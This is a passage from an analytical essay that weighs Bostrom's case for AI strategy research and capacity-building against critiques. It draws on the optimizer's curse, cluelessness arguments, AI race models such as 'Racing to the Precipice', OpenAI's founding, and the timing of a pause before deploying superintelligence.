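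80,000 Hours acknowledges drawbacks to this work. There are few jobs, and employers are very selective. Researchers often theorise about AI systems and political conditions that do not exist yet, so they have trouble checking their conclusions. Their ideas are usually several steps away from a policy, which makes it harder to influence governments or companies. It might also be better to deal with the dangers already apparent and leave the speculative questions until people know more and may have AI tools to help. The organisation replies that nobody knows which risks will prove most urgent, and that it makes sense for some people to look ahead while others work on nearer problems.

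### What funders say

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began supporting AI safety work in 2015. In the *2025 Letter from the CEO*, its chief executive recalls that a shortage of talent and a lack of "strategic clarity" held it back at first. The foundation mainly funded training for new researchers and early research centres, and let them explore different approaches. Bostrom had recommended much the same. But the chief executive says the foundation funded talent because the field was so small, and mentions the lack of clarity as an obstacle. Nothing in the passage suggests that the foundation took its approach from Bostrom.

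The foundation still funds training and institutions. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, it now also funds technical and policy safeguards and efforts to make AI's capabilities and risks more visible. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, listed strategic analysis among several kinds of work eligible for grants, typically of $200,000 to $2 million a year. It gave strategic analysis no special priority over the others, which included law, policy and international coordination.

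Joe Carlsmith, a former senior adviser at Open Philanthropy who has since moved to Anthropic, comes closest to Bostrom's reasoning. In an endorsement for Forethought's *Donate* page, written after he left Open Philanthropy, he calls the group well worth funding, partly because work like Forethought's helps people notice that the strategic landscape "may be different from what we thought" and adjust their priorities. Bostrom gave almost the same reason for seeking crucial considerations, though Carlsmith does not cite him.

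## Where the argument is disputed

In his endorsement, Carlsmith assumes that people who understand the strategic situation better will choose better priorities. Critics have questioned that assumption and several other parts of Bostrom's argument, including his preference for projects that help across many scenarios.

### Is robustness a good test?

The participant in *Superintelligence 29* who called this preference ambiguity aversion also suggested in its defence that people overrate their own plans. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this can happen without wishful thinking, because anyone who compares several uncertain estimates and picks the highest will tend to pick one that is too high. *Optimizer's curse*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats their simplest example. Three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random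 error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate back towards what one would have expected beforehand. In the simplest case, where projects are worth zero on average and everything follows a bell curve, the correction is

corrected value = estimate × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the projects' true values and E is the variance of the error. Take V = 25. A speculative project with an estimate of 10 and an error variance of 100 is really worth about 2. A robust project with an estimate of only 6 but an error variance of 6.25 is worth 4.8. Someone who cares only about expected value should choose the robust project, so Bostrom's test doesn't depend on a dislike of unknown odds. It does depend on knowing roughly how wrong one's estimates tend to be.

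Anthony DiGiovanni denies that anyone knows this about the far future. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, condenses a series of posts about "unawareness", which means that we haven't thought of some possible outcomes and picture the others only vaguely. The argument has three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another for the good of everyone, we need grounds to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would rate it higher.
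2. If our picture of the consequences is vague enough, we have no such grounds, and the actions are incomparable.
3. Our picture is that vague for every pair of actions.

DiGiovanni represents the value of an action as a range instead of a single number. Suppose the value of recruiting safety researchers, relative to doing nothing, is anywhere from −20 to +30, depending on one's assumptions. On this view, recruiting is better than doing nothing only if its value is positive under every reasonable set of assumptions, and here some reasonable assumptions make it negative.

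DiGiovanni also counts capacity-building among six approaches that fail, and cites Bostrom's Oxford talk as one source for the approach. Building a movement may draw attention to a dangerous technology. Even saving money for later could backfire if other donors did the same and left an urgent project without funds.

One common reply is that the unknown benefits and harms should cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing which are greater is no reason to think them exactly equal, and that discovering one new consideration would upset the balance anyway. Another reply is that people are hardly clueless about ordinary decisions, even though they never foresee all the consequences. DiGiovanni thinks we understand everyday life much better, and that attempts to improve the whole future have a worse record of reversals. Bostrom explained the difference in much the same way in 2014.

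Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, announced the winners of a competition that drew 76 essays critiquing this argument. They report that the three judges awarded prizes but had not significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three, so the judges' verdict is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

If DiGiovanni is right, Bostrom can't claim that capacity-building is safer than other work. But the argument applies equally to technical safety work, so it gives no reason to reverse his ranking. In DiGiovanni's online question session, *AMA* (2026), a reader asked whether we are clueless because nobody has developed the relevant theory yet or because no theory could help. DiGiovanni thought it was mostly because the theory hasn't been developed. If so, somebody should try to develop it, which would be strategic analysis in Bostrom's sense. DiGiovanni suggests starting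 by comparing fields in which crucial considerations have turned up at different rates, to see which forecasting methods still work as the rate increases.

### Can analysis progress without practice?

A commenter on the 2019 article by Rozendal and colleagues doubted that people could find many more crucial considerations just by thinking. The commenter believed that plenty remained, but that effective altruists had mostly exhausted strategy research done without data or knowledge of tactics. Given the resources already spent at places like Bostrom's institute, the commenter would have expected more specific results from the previous five years. The commenter preferred work such as collecting data on AI spending and interviewing American officials about how they understood the technology.

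The article's writers agreed that strategy research without any data would be useless, but thought that a small amount of data could support a lot of valuable analysis and that deciding which data to collect was itself a strategic question. They also conceded that companies can test a strategy against their profits, while organisations working on existential risk have no such feedback. The commenter pointed out that the two sides were making different predictions, and invited the writers to prove theirs right by producing valuable results within a few years. The successes that 80,000 Hours lists for macrostrategy do not show which prediction was right, because several began before 2019.

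The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had faced a similar choice six years earlier, when it moved most of its effort from strategy and outreach to mathematics. In its plan for that year, MIRI (2013) still rated good strategic research highly, and one of its researchers, Carl Shulman, was to spend nearly the whole year on it. But MIRI described such research as "difficult to purchase". Few people had the knowledge to contribute, and the experts had written down too little for newcomers to catch up easily. Mathematics also attracted academics more easily, and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it.

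These reasons are mostly about staffing. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, gave a reason closer to the commenter's in October 2013, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. He expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to build safe systems, not "from a philosopher's chair". One example was the question of how many possible AIs close to a safe design would have goals worse than indifference to humanity. If many would, a safety project that nearly succeeds could be worse than no safety work at all, so the answer might be a crucial consideration. Muehlhauser also hoped that the mathematicians would think about strategy, and was starting a reading group for them on a draft of *Superintelligence*.

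Muehlhauser also suspected that Bostrom and a few others had already found most of the easy insights, and was unsure whether the book contained any new to insiders. This counts against Bostrom's claim that strategic analysis was elastic, meaning that extra effort would bring much more progress. A critic replied that insights in a few people's heads were of little use to anyone else, and that writing publicly about strategy had not proved very hard. On that view, plenty of easy and useful work remained, even if much of it was explaining what insiders already knew.

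Analysis can sometimes foresee a disaster. Muehlhauser's *Strategic research on AI risk*, written the year before MIRI changed direction, gives the example of Norman Rasmussen's study of nuclear power plants, which correctly predicted several details of the later accident at Three Mile Island. But Rasmussen was studying a kind of machine that already existed. In 2014 nobody could examine an advanced AI system in the same way, so the example is a better argument for strategic analysis now than it was when Bostrom wrote.

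Practice also helps people decide which arguments deserve their time, because an engineer can discard a theory when the machine it describes doesn't work. Another participant in *Superintelligence 29* pointed out that anyone looking for crucial considerations has to seek out challenges to their firmest beliefs, and asked how they could do so without taking every crackpot theory seriously. Bostrom's chapter does not explain how to do this.

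### Can analysis or recruitment do harm?

Bostrom makes an exception for harmful strategic information, and he had already helped to describe a case of it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than safety does. The "enmity" e measures how much teams mind losing, from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

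Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the danger in the 1/n of races it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so every team chooses

s = μ / (en)

or complete safety if that number exceeds 1.

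If everybody knows everybody's capability, the strongest team watches the runner-up. With a lead of Δ it can afford a safety level of Δ/e, because the runner-up then gains nothing by taking more risk to overtake it. A narrow lead leaves very little room for safety. With two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
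|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the AI race model in "Racing to the Precipice", by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. Once teams know their own capabilities, learning about each other's increases the risk between bitter rivals but can reduce it between milder ones. In the 2016 journal version, Armstrong and colleagues made their advice conditional on these results holding in more realistic models.

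The earlier results held only in part when Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a role, so that the team with the best score usually wins but not always. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut corners. The first effect is larger, making public information safer than private information, unless the race is highly "decisive", meaning that a small lead almost guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues also recall that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

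Within ten years, openness went from seeming to increase the danger to seeming to reduce it in a wide range of races. Strategic analysis had made progress, but anyone who encouraged secrecy because of the 2013 model might have increased the danger. The later model leaves open how decisive the race to build AI is, and finding out takes evidence about real companies and governments.

Capacity-building can do harm if the people it attracts decide to build AI themselves. Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014. Sam Altman, in the blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), called it the best thing he had seen on the topic. In December 2015, Musk, Altman and several others founded OpenAI. Altman had told Musk in an email, later made public during Musk's lawsuit against the company, that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would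 be good for someone other than Google to do it first. This is nearly the third of the seven steps in Bostrom's example of an argument about nanotechnology, which says that responsible people must build the dangerous thing before irresponsible people do.

OpenAI might have been founded without the book, since Musk and Altman had other reasons to worry about Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014. But they were the sort of wealthy and capable readers Bostrom hoped to reach, and they added a competitor. In the 2013 model, with e and μ both equal to 1 and full information, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 75%. But every team in the model has the same motives, so it can't be used to test the founders' hope that a more careful company would make the race safer.

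### What can people leave to AI?

Bostrom thought that some of the best mathematicians and philosophers might want to change fields, partly because machines could soon outdo them. The same reasoning could be used to argue for leaving strategy to AI. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that people can postpone some problems but not others. Nanotechnology, for instance, will probably arrive late enough for advanced AI to help manage it. But a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and a later superintelligence could not restore the balance of power if that group controlled it.

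Some opportunities also disappear before superintelligence arrives. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of having everything. They could agree to share while neither knows who will win the race, but afterwards the winner would have no reason to share. Treaties also take years to negotiate. And because leaders stay in office for years, those in charge during an intelligence explosion may have been chosen well before it.

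*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI to improve big-picture strategic thinking before the intelligence explosion is over. It also warns that AI might discover crucial considerations that people then ignore because of institutional inertia or wariness of AI persuasion.

Forethought expects AI to bring the fastest progress in subjects that researchers can advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and slower progress in those that need long or expensive experiments. Much of strategic analysis is reasoning, so AI might advance it quickly too.

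But strategy is harder to check than mathematics. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in the language Lean, so nobody has to trust the judgement of whoever found it. No such program can verify an argument that a pause would do more harm than good, so people will still have to judge it, and they need time to become good at that. They can therefore hand over much of the labour of strategic analysis sooner than they can hand over the decisions.

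### Does the ranking survive a near deadline?

Andrew Ng compared dangerous AI to overpopulation on Mars, a problem hundreds or thousands of years away. But in March 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* said there was a serious chance that AI far smarter than humans would arrive within ten years. Ng's reason for not working on safety is also much weaker now, because researchers can experiment on AI systems far more capable than any that existed when he gave it.

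A participant in *Superintelligence 29* had proposed a compromise in which people like Ng could go on thinking that technical safety work was premature, but would name in advance the test result or expert forecast that would change their minds. Ten years later, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly suggested that governments agree on a trigger, such as AI doing half the labour of machine learning researchers. Without one, each advance may look too small to justify a response.

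A near deadline hurts capacity-building most. Suppose a safety researcher gives up a year of research to recruit someone who needs two years of training. If the deadline is ten years away, the recruit can contribute eight years of work. If it is three years away, the recruit can contribute only one, which just replaces the year the researcher gave up. Donations and political support can still come quickly, but training the next generation of scientists takes years.

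Strategic analysis loses less of its value, as long as it can produce answers in weeks or months. A government choosing this year between a pause and faster progress needs to know which is better, and would have little time to correct a mistake. Questions whose answers would take a decade to affect anything should now give way to technical work. Ord's view that people should choose directions and build up the field early also implies that they should do more direct work later, so changing emphasis in 2026 is compatible with Bostrom's 2014 ranking.

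Bostrom returned to the deadline in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he seems at first to reverse his position. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of his models, it is best to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

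A stripped-down calculation shows why a short pause can make sense. Let m be the share of people who die each year and p the risk of catastrophe if the launch goes ahead now. Waiting another year improves a living person's chance of seeing a good outcome only if the risk falls by more than about

m × (1 − p)

If m is 1% and p is 20%, the risk has to fall by at least 0.8 percentage points a year. Safety researchers might manage that easily in the first months after they get a finished system to test, but further progress might then be too slow to justify the deaths.

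The paper considers only the interests of people alive now, and Bostrom had already said in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* that those interests favour speed. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should still accept a long delay for a small reduction in risk. The paper therefore changes the moral standpoint without refuting the earlier argument, though Bostrom now gives a whole paper to a point he once left to an endnote. The pause near the end is also similar to what he proposed in his Oxford talk, where he wanted the leading project to be far enough ahead to slow down.

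Nobody can be sure in advance that a leading project would slow down. Several AI companies have published safety policies that set out when they would hold back a model, but such a policy is easy to follow until doing so means falling behind a rival. Bostrom's ideal team would have to give up much more, since it would abandon a promising design altogether.

Competition is a large part of what makes a long pause difficult. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, firms would prefer to stop if and only if their competitors do. If they can't see clearly whether the others have stopped, each holds out in the hope that another will stop first. More information about rivals would help here, because firms need to know whether the others are holding back, not only what they are capable of. A long pause would therefore probably require competitors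 to stop together and have a way to check on one another.
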